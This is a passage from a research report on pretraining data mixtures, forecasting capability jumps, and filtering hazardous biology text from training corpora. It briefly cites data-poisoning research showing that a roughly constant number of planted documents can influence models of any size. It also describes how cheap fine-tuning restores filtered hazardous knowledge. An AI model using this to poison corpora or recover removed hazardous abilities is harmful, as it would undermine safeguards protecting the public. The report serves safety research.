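4. Average the 100 mixtures with the best predictions, and train the large model on that average.

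RegMix trained 512 models with 1 million parameters on different mixtures of 17 sources, using 1 billion tokens each. These runs took about 2% of the compute needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. To test the predictions from the small runs, RegMix trained 64 models of that larger size on other mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings by loss on web text had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order. The mixture that RegMix chose did better than all 64.

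That correlation came from a statistical model built from decision trees. A simple weighted sum of the shares reached only 0.88, partly because sources affect each other. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) reanalysed the same runs and found several sources that looked weak on their own but were useful in combination with web text.

Other researchers use a fixed formula, called a data mixing law, in place of decision trees. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed this one:

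L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 × r_1 + t_i2 × r_2 + … + t_in × r_n)

Here L_i is the loss on text from source i, and r_j is the share of source j in the mixture. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and k_i sets the size of the rest. The constant t_ij describes how training on source j affects the loss on source i, and is negative if that training lowers the loss.

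Suppose, as an invented example, that c is 1 and k is 1.5 for legal text, and that only legal training text affects the loss on legal text, with t = −2. The loss is then 2.50 with no legal text in the mixture, 2.23 with 10%, 2.01 with 20% and 1.82 with 30%. Each extra ten percentage points cuts the part of the loss above 1 by 18%.

To choose a mixture for a larger model, Ye and his co-authors extrapolate the loss of each small run, first to longer training and then to larger models, and fit the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of the chosen mixture, performed about as well as one trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps.

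The results depend on how accurately researchers estimate the constants. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods often estimated them poorly, which made the methods' results inconsistent.

### Does the ranking of mixtures stay the same?

RegMix relies on rank invariance, the assumption that mixtures keep the same order from best to worst as models grow and train longer. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same assumption to methods that optimise a mixture on a small model and apply it directly to a large one. Methods that extrapolate losses allow the order to change, but assume each mixture's loss follows a smooth trend.

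In *DataDecide*, the broadest test of small-run rankings, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora with three random seeds. The corpora differed in their sources and filtering. For each pair of corpora, the researchers checked whether results from small models correctly predicted which one would produce better 1-billion-parameter models, judged by ten multiple-choice tests.

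Experiments on models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for a larger model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so roughly 60 predictions were wrong. Fitting trends across several model sizes was no more accurate for the same compute, even though trends can in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, and a ranking at one size can't. The fitted trends often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

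The reliability of small runs varied greatly between tests. On a set of easy science questions, small runs that used 100,000 times less compute than the target models ranked the corpora consistently. On three other tests, small runs were useless until their compute passed a certain level, and then became steadily more reliable.

How well small runs predict larger ones also depends on the measure being predicted. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, trained models of several sizes on the same 55 mixtures and checked how well the smaller models predicted the ranking of models with 510 million parameters. Models with 70 million parameters predicted the ranking well for loss on general web text. They did so much less accurately when the mixtures had to be ranked correctly on three averages at once: loss on seven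 training sources, loss on examples from several tests, and loss over both.

This helps explain why RegMix worked with such tiny models, since its main check used only the loss on web text. Its models were also closer in size to the 70-million-parameter models than they seem, because RegMix's count leaves out the parameters that represent individual tokens. Counted the same way, the 70-million-parameter models had only 2.6 million. Belenki and colleagues chose 280-million-parameter models for their own trials.

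Small runs also rank the best mixtures less reliably than they rank the full set. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, trained 96 reference models on 50 billion tokens each and compared their rankings with those from smaller runs. With 2 billion tokens per trial, the average rank correlation was 0.53 across all the mixtures but only 0.20 among the top quarter. With 12 billion tokens, the figures were 0.82 and 0.57. Correlations normally fall when the candidates are similar, but the top mixtures are the ones a developer has to choose between.

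In these trials, mixtures were easiest to rank on mathematics and hardest to rank on general knowledge and common sense, whereas mathematics was the hardest in DataDecide. This is probably because small runs can only rank mixtures whose scores differ by more than the noise. Li and his co-authors found that an even mixture and one chosen by hand differed by less than one point on the general tests, but by nearly five points in mathematics.

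### When the small model is badly tuned

Some apparent failures of small runs come from poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that developers fix before training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

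Small models need more tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well. About 8% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. At those rates, 16 random attempts with the smaller model or four with the larger one have about a 73% chance of including a good combination.

Poor tuning could therefore make a good mixture look bad in a small trial, especially if different mixtures need different settings. But better tuning may not solve the problems specific to data. Lourie and colleagues kept the data fixed, and they expect research on data to need different techniques.

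### How repetition misleads a short trial

A shorter run can favour the wrong mixture even if the model stays the same size. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this error to how many times the model trains on a small source. If a source has n tokens and makes up a share h of a run of T tokens, the model makes T × h/n passes over it. A shorter run makes fewer passes, so the trial can barely repeat scarce text that the full run would repeat many times.

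The solution is to shrink the source along with the run. If both are S times smaller, the number of passes is

(T/S) × h / (n/S) = T × h/n

which is the same as in the full run.

The researchers mixed WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, with web text that they never had to repeat. If WikiText made up 15% of the full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the model would make about 4.8 passes over it (3.74 billion × 0.15/117 million). An ordinary trial one-sixteenth as long would make only 0.3 passes. If the researchers also kept just a sixteenth of the WikiText articles, about 7.3 million tokens, the trial would make 4.8 passes, as in the full run.

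They looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on held-out WikiText, varying the shares in steps of five percentage points. They repeated the experiment with 120 million tokens of medical abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The table shows the difference between the share of web text chosen in a one-sixteenth trial and the best share in the full run. An error of 0.10 means ten percentage points.

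| Parameters | WikiText, ordinary trial | WikiText, matched passes | PubMed, ordinary trial | PubMed, matched passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

For the largest model, the best mixture for the full-length run was 85% web text and 15% WikiText. The WikiText share from the ordinary trial was off by 0.85, so the trial had favored WikiText alone. That mixture is reasonable for a short run, which goes through the articles twice, but the full run would go through them 32 times.

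Matching the number of passes over WikiText made the results worse for the smallest model. At full length, that model did best with about 24 passes, compared with about five for the two largest. A one-sixteenth trial with matched passes therefore left it with too little distinct text to learn from.

The main benefit of a matched trial is that it uses fewer tokens. Zhou and colleagues could also extrapolate the best share for the largest model on WikiText to within 0.09 from ordinary trials of two different lengths, but this took about 19% of the full run's tokens for each mixture tested, compared with 6% for one matched trial. When they mixed both small sources with web text, one matched trial was not enough, but with two they found the best mixture for the 757-million-parameter model.

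These experiments kept the model size fixed, so they show how to correct for a shorter run but not for a smaller model. They also measured only the loss on the scarce text. A developer who cares about other abilities might prefer a different mixture.

### What a threshold does to a trial

The biography experiment showed that a source's share of the mixture can be too low for a small model but high enough for a larger one. A proxy run will then show no benefit from the source, however carefully the developer tunes the run. Gu and colleagues warn that small models tested on a small domain may give "little to no predictive signal" about larger ones.

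Their threshold formula shows how large the gap can be. With the exponent they measured, each tenfold cut in model size means that facts must be about 14 times as common, relative to the rest of the text, for the model to learn them. Suppose that a full-size model starts to learn a uniform collection of facts when it makes up 0.5% of the mixture. If the formula holds over the whole range, smaller models would need these shares:

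| Size of the model | Share needed |
|---|---|
| Full size | 0.5% |
| One-tenth | 7% |
| One-hundredth | 50% |
| One-thousandth | 93% |

A developer who tested shares of 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% in a model one-tenth the full size would see no gain at any of them, even though the full-size model would cross its threshold within that range.

The trial could even make the source look harmful, because adding it leaves less room for other text. With a 30% share of biographies, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from them, while its loss on web text rose by 0.05 and its average accuracy on five general tests fell by 2.09 points. A developer judging by these results would remove the biographies. One who kept such a source for other reasons would have no warning that a larger model might suddenly learn it.

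The statistical model fitted to the trials can also hide a threshold. In the data mixing law, if adding a source lowers the loss at all, the first addition lowers it most. The biographies had the opposite pattern. The law predicted losses well when Ye and his co-authors tested it on mixtures of code, books and web text, but these are large, varied sources in which single thresholds tend to average out. Decision trees can represent a sudden step, but only if some of the trial runs fall on each side of it. RegMix makes this less likely for small sources because it bases its random mixtures on how much text each source has. This avoids mixtures that a developer could never supply at full size, but as a result few trials give a small source a large share.

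Some shortcuts could make the opposite mistake and predict a benefit that never appears. Belenki and colleagues train one model on each source, then estimate the result of a mixture by averaging the models' predicted probabilities, weighted by each source's share. A model trained only on biographies would learn them easily, so the average would improve gradually as their share rose, even at shares where a model trained on the real mixture would learn nothing from them. The researchers also feed these estimates into a statistical model fitted to real mixtures, which could correct some of the error.

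Matching the number of passes could cause a similar mistake. In a one-sixteenth trial with one-sixteenth of the source, each remaining fact appears as many times as in the full run, but in one-sixteenth of the tokens. It is therefore 16 times as frequent, and the threshold formula depends on frequency. Raising frequency this way had a strong effect when Gu and colleagues discarded some of the biographies. The model recalled about 40% of the original collection when 56.25% of the people were left, but almost nothing when 62.5% were left.

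The formula suggests a compromise that nobody seems to have tested: a developer could make the model, the run and the source all ten times smaller. The number of passes would stay the same, and each fact would become ten times as frequent, while the frequency needed to learn it would rise about 14-fold. The trial would slightly underestimate what the full-size model learns, but it would be much closer to the full run than a trial that shrank only the model or only the source.

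### Which measurements help?

In DataDecide, small models were so bad at two programming tests that their accuracy was almost useless for predicting which corpora would be best for larger models. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability the small models gave to the correct answer, they could pick the better corpus about 80% of the time. Measures that also penalised the probability given to wrong answers were less useful in small models.

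The same change did not help with two mathematics tests, where predictions of the larger models' accuracy stayed close to guessing. Small runs could still predict which corpora would lead larger models to assign more probability to the correct answers. Accuracy may have been hard to predict because even the 1-billion-parameter models solved too few problems for their accuracy to rank the corpora reliably.

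Loss predicts performance on a task best when it is measured on text that resembles the task. Among the 510-million-parameter models that Belenki and colleagues trained, the average loss on examples from four tests had a rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy on ten other tests. The average loss on the seven training sources had a correlation of only 0.28 with that accuracy. A developer interested in legal reasoning should therefore measure loss on legal questions and answers.

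A model well below a threshold would show little progress on any of these measures, because they can only detect learning that has already happened.

Trials at several model sizes can help with this problem, although they did not improve the overall rankings in DataDecide. To locate the threshold, Gu and colleagues divided biographies of 10,000 invented people into 100 groups, some of which appeared far more often in the training text than others. Together, the biographies made up 1% of the mixture. For each model, they checked the groups from most common to rarest and noted where recall first fell below 80%. The threshold frequency fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes as model size increased.

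A developer could use the same design to estimate which facts a larger model will learn. The developer could do one run at each of several small sizes and extrapolate the trend, whereas a single run with every fact equally common might show only that the model learned none of them. Skills are harder to predict this way because their examples vary in difficulty and a developer may not know which examples teach the same skill.

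### How large were the models in these tests?

Most published checks stop at about 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 1.17 billion parameters and 3.8 billion tokens. In the RegMix experiments, Liu and colleagues also compared mixtures in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and found that their method beat human selection.

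Some newer formulas include model size directly. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* reports that a few small runs are enough to estimate the constants and predict losses for larger models and new mixtures. Dai and Zheng's formula accounts for competition for capacity. In their own experiments, the mixtures chosen with it gave a lower loss than those from four earlier methods in all four settings. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) tested its chosen mixtures on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which about 1.2 billion were active for each token. With less compute, these mixtures led to better test scores than the alternatives.

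NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has ten times as many parameters as the largest of these models and trained on 200 times as many tokens as the 7-billion-parameter RegMix models. The published checks also mostly compare average losses or test scores across broad sources. A method could do well on all of these checks and still fail to predict a narrow ability that appears only in the full-size model.

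## Can forecasts of capability see a data-driven jump coming?

Most forecasts would miss a data-driven jump because they are based on compute, loss or release dates and leave out the training data. Tests on smaller models already trained on the new data can give some warning, but only over a short range. Progress at the frontier has been fast and fairly steady. The latest record-setting model is clearly above the trend, but outsiders can't tell whether its training data is the reason.

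### What goes into a forecast

| Method | Starting point | When a change of data would register |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-to-accuracy curve | Losses of small models | Before the full run, if the small models train on the new data and can learn from it |
| Observational scaling law | Test scores of many existing models | After someone tests a model trained on the new data |
| Trend over time | Scores and release dates | After the new model comes out |
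| Fine-tuning or sampling probe | Extra training for a weaker model, or many answers from it | Before the full run, if the weaker model trained on the new data |

In 2024, Meta forecast how accurately its largest Llama 3 model would answer a set of grade-school science questions. It trained small models, measured their loss on the correct answers, and extrapolated that loss to the compute of the full run. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy, partly using older Llama 2 models, and used the curve to convert the extrapolated loss into a predicted accuracy. The full run used almost 4,000 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs, but the forecast was only slightly too low.

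Errors in the loss can grow when a forecaster converts it to accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that accuracy on a four-option test is

25% + 70% / (1 + e^(10 × (ℓ − 0.9)))

where ℓ is the loss on the correct answers. A loss of 0.9 then gives an accuracy of 60%, and a loss of 0.8 gives 76%. Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate loss.

A new corpus can change how fast the loss falls, and sometimes also the accuracy a model reaches at a given loss. Repeating the small training runs on the new corpus accounts for both changes, unless the small models are below a data threshold. In that case, their losses barely respond to the new source, so the forecast also shows little effect at full size.

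Observational scaling laws can be fitted without training new models. The 2024 paper that introduced them collected the test scores of about 100 public models and found that three underlying measures of ability accounted for about 97% of the variation. Within a model family, these measures rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves from the measures to harder tasks and used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would perform. For example, they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

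In this framework, a better corpus makes a model family look more efficient, since its models get more ability from the same compute. This works for broad improvements. But data that taught one narrow skill might hardly affect the three shared measures, and the forecast for that skill would then be wrong.

### Probing a weaker model

Fine-tuning probes come from *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), by Snell and colleagues. The method relies on the fact that practice on a task lets weaker models beat chance:

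1. Take several models that are too weak to do the task, and fine-tune each on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount, find the pretraining loss at which models start to beat chance. With more task data, weaker models succeed.
3. Fit a curve to this shift and extend it back to almost no task data. This gives the loss at which an ordinary model should begin to succeed.

Snell and colleagues tried this on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. In some cases, they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year, so a fourfold increase takes about ten months.

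Snell and colleagues also proposed the probe as a way to judge pretraining data using little compute. A developer could adapt this to forecast a jump by training two small models, one on the old corpus and one on the new, and giving both the same fine-tuning. If the model trained on the new corpus needed much less task data to succeed, the new corpus would probably make the ability appear earlier in full-size models too.

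A change of corpus can shift the relation between loss and ability, so a developer can't simply reuse a probe fitted to models trained on the old corpus. No developer seems to have published a fine-tuning forecast for a frontier model across a change of corpus.

A sampling probe counts rare successes and tracks them across model sizes. Suppose three successively larger models solve a kind of problem 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.1% of the time. In 100,000 answers from each, roughly 10, 30 and 100 would be correct, enough to show the success rate roughly tripling at each step. If none of a model's 100,000 answers is correct, its success rate is probably below about 0.003%, but the method can't predict how soon that rate will rise.

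Both probes can mislead. Fine-tuning may teach the skill itself, which makes the ability look closer than it is. A small model below the threshold for a new source can fail both probes.

### The trend in time horizons

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

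*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a more recent doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

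METR's estimate of the doubling time depends partly on which tasks it uses. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. However, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

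An uneven scale can create a false jump, unlike an error that affects all models equally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving model would appear to jump when it reached the 2-to-30-minute range.

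### Does any release stand clear of the trend?

Single measurements of the time horizon are too noisy to show whether forecasts can anticipate a jump. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a case that looked like one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have predicted about 8 hours, and one of seven months about 6.4. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both predictions as well as a thirteenfold jump.

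In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of 15 to 40. By March that seemed much too low to her. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her original forecast, but on a new and harder set of tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better measure because it combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) came out. A line fitted to the 13 record-setting models from then until June 2026 passes within about two points of every one of them, even though they include products of three companies and span several generations. Any changes developers made to their data in that period produced no visible jump in general ability.

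The next records were further from the line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. The fitted line, extended to that date, gives about 168. Fable 5.2 is about six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it. That gap is nearly three times as large as for any of the earlier records, and larger than the uncertainty in recent leading scores, typically about three points either way. Bogaart and colleagues agree that the score is above the trend but note that it is "just one data point".

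### A jump or a faster trend?

A jump raises the level once and leaves the later rate of progress unchanged, whereas a faster trend keeps rising further above the old one. One high score can't distinguish them, so forecasters need scores from later releases. Suppose the index had been rising by 14 points a year. If it jumped by six points and then went on rising at the same rate, it would be six points above the old line after five months and after a year. If the rate doubled to 28 points a year instead, with no jump, the index would also be about six points above the old line after five months, but 14 points above it after a year.

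A forecaster can notice a faster trend and adjust within a few releases, but a jump has already happened by the time the first score appears. Earlier evidence mostly points to faster trends. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. He saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

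METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) graphed the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models over time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in several ways. According to dprkay, METR had argued against a jump alone as the explanation, but the points also fitted a jump at the arrival of Mythos, a family of larger models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. With so few points, whether the graph shows a jump depends largely on the choice of trend line.

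### Can anyone trace a departure to data?

Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether data put Fable 5.2 above the line. The company doesn't publish the model's training mixture, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its assessment. A larger model, more reinforcement learning, and AI help with the research could each produce the same score.

The best-documented change of pace is also hard to explain. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. But the first reasoning models in the index came out five months later. The best score among non-reasoning models had risen by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, from GPT-4 to a later version of GPT-4 Turbo, and then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months. The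 early scores are uncertain by several points, but reasoning models can't explain a speed-up among non-reasoning models. Possible causes include better data, bigger models and better post-training.

Separating these causes would take a controlled comparison like those in the small experiments. As a simpler version, developers could privately score saved checkpoints from just before and just after a change in the training mixture. An index published after release cannot replace this test.

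### The record of past forecasts

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

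Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. He placed his forecasts about halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one, but progress stayed on the newer one. He also overlooked that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes can produce misses without a sudden jump. Still, FrontierMath scores more than doubled in nine months, while the general index stayed close to its trend line until at least June. One ability can therefore improve much faster than forecast with little visible effect on the average.

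Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July 2026.

These records don't test whether people can foresee a data-driven jump, because the forecasters predicted scores without knowing what the next corpus would contain. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that experts disagree about how predictable sudden gains are in general, and that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make such gains easier to forecast. The experts may disagree partly because they have different quantities in mind. A general index can follow a straight line for almost two years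 even if, as in the re-examination of 46 tasks, most individual tasks don't improve predictably.

The trends also cover only some abilities. METR's tasks are largely software tasks with answers a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. Where success is harder to check, the measurements are much coarser. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff rated models on designing new evaluations, and the best rating rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Two ratings a year apart can't distinguish a jump from steady improvement, and many specialised skills aren't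 tracked even this closely.

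## Could a dangerous ability depend on a small part of the corpus?

Some dangerous abilities depend on a small part of the corpus. In one experiment, removing about 8% of the training documents lowered a model's score to the level of guessing on one of two tests of hazardous biology knowledge, with almost no effect on its general ability. This probably applies only to abilities that require specific facts. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, so it is unlikely to depend on any one part of the corpus.

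If removing text takes an ability away, putting the text back should restore it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that restores hazardous text in steps and measures the ability, so it is unclear whether the ability would return gradually or at a threshold.

### Removing text about hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They compiled a list of about 6,000 specialist terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strict filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% of those in a late phase of curated data. The milder filter did the same in pretraining, but it removed only 5.0% in the late phase because it kept flagged documents that a classifier labeled harmless.

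The researchers tested the models on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

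| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the drop. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and one of the filtered models extra practice with such questions, both improved by about two points and the gap remained.

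The relevant text was probably much less than 8% of the corpus. On a set of labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

Anthropic found a smaller effect when it removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing, so the filter removed a third of that margin. Scores on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly. Anthropic did not publish the share of text it removed.

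The text that matters can be hard to identify. Chen and colleagues also tried a two-step filter, in which a second classifier checked the documents flagged by the first. The second classifier had done best on artificial test documents, but the model trained with this filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained with no filter.

### A small part can be spread across many documents

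*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous ability. It compares removing whole medical documents from the training data with removing only individual medical tokens. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages.

Removing tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. With document removal, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less. Models trained with either method scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects unrelated to biology.

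The difference arises because medical text is scattered across many documents. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical. They also mention that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. A developer could therefore remove every document about a subject and still leave much of the relevant text in the corpus.

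Models also learn about a subject from text on neighbouring subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a model with 254 million parameters on the rest. The model got worse at predicting biology articles, and worse still when they also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

### Larger models lose more

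Rathi and Radford found that filtering affected larger models more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same in models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations, and the researchers measured how well the predictions correlated with laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much of the difference was due to chance. Maiwald and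 colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

The gap widens because larger models learn more from the text that the filter would have removed. Restoring that text should therefore help larger models more than smaller ones. This fits the biography experiment, since the threshold frequency derived from it falls as models grow.

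The trend might reverse at frontier scale. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses. A growing corpus makes this more likely, because a filter that misses 2% of hazardous documents will let through ten times as many when the corpus is ten times larger. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful text in a corpus. That research found that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.

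### Would the ability return gradually or suddenly?

A removal experiment usually compares all of the text with none of it, so it doesn't show what happens in between. Suppose a model learns a fact after seeing it 100 times. In one collection, facts appear between 100 and 1 million times, with equal numbers of facts appearing 100 to 1,000 times, 1,000 to 10,000 times, and so on. In another, every fact appears 5,000 times.

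| Share of the collection restored | Facts learned if frequencies vary | Facts learned if all are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0% |
| 1% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 75% | 100% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

An experiment that tested only the first and last rows would give the same result for both collections. Real text about a hazardous subject is probably more like the first collection, and uniform synthetic text would be more like the second.

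The closest thing to a dose-response test used a harmless subject. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English children's stories mixed with different amounts of Spanish. The loss on Spanish text fell quickly when the training data contained even a little Spanish. This looks more like diminishing returns than a threshold, although the average loss could hide sudden gains in individual words or rules.

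Two less direct results have a similar pattern:

- Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their filter's labels. The first few errors weakened the filter a lot, and further errors made less difference. The errors also removed some harmless text, so this was not purely a test of adding medical text back.
- In the protein models with 650 million parameters, removing 0.11% of the training entries raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing 4.8% raised it by 0.161, so 42 times as much filtering had only 1.6 times the effect. But the two filters also removed different kinds of protein, and the narrower one targeted a group that the unfiltered model predicted especially well.

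None of these experiments found a threshold, but an ability that rises fastest with the first small amounts of data can have much the same practical effect. If a developer has thoroughly filtered out a subject, letting a small part of it back in could produce most of the gain between one model and the next. The developer could do this by accident, for instance by loosening a filter or licensing a new collection of scientific papers.

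O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with a much weaker filter, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, but they left it out of their table of results. Testing it on hazardous biology would be easy and would add a data point between the filtered and unfiltered models.

### Adding the text back after training

Fine-tuning a filtered model on the missing text can also restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore it.

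However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the tokens used to train the models. Maiwald and colleagues describe this as roughly the amount needed to recover the lost performance. In their experiments, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of it, even in the largest model, for less than $80 of computing time. If a developer added such text late in training, the extra compute would be negligible.

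How quickly fine-tuning restores an ability helps show whether the ability was missing or merely hidden. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model that had learned biology and then undergone unlearning, a procedure meant to erase knowledge, recovered within 50 fine-tuning steps. Models trained on filtered data took 325 to 350. Rathi and Radford also found that unlearned models improved steeply within a few steps, while filtered models improved more gradually. This suggests that the filtered models had to learn the material. However, repeated fine-tuning at a late stage may not produce the same learning curve as adding the text to pretraining.

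### Abilities that depend on facts or on skills

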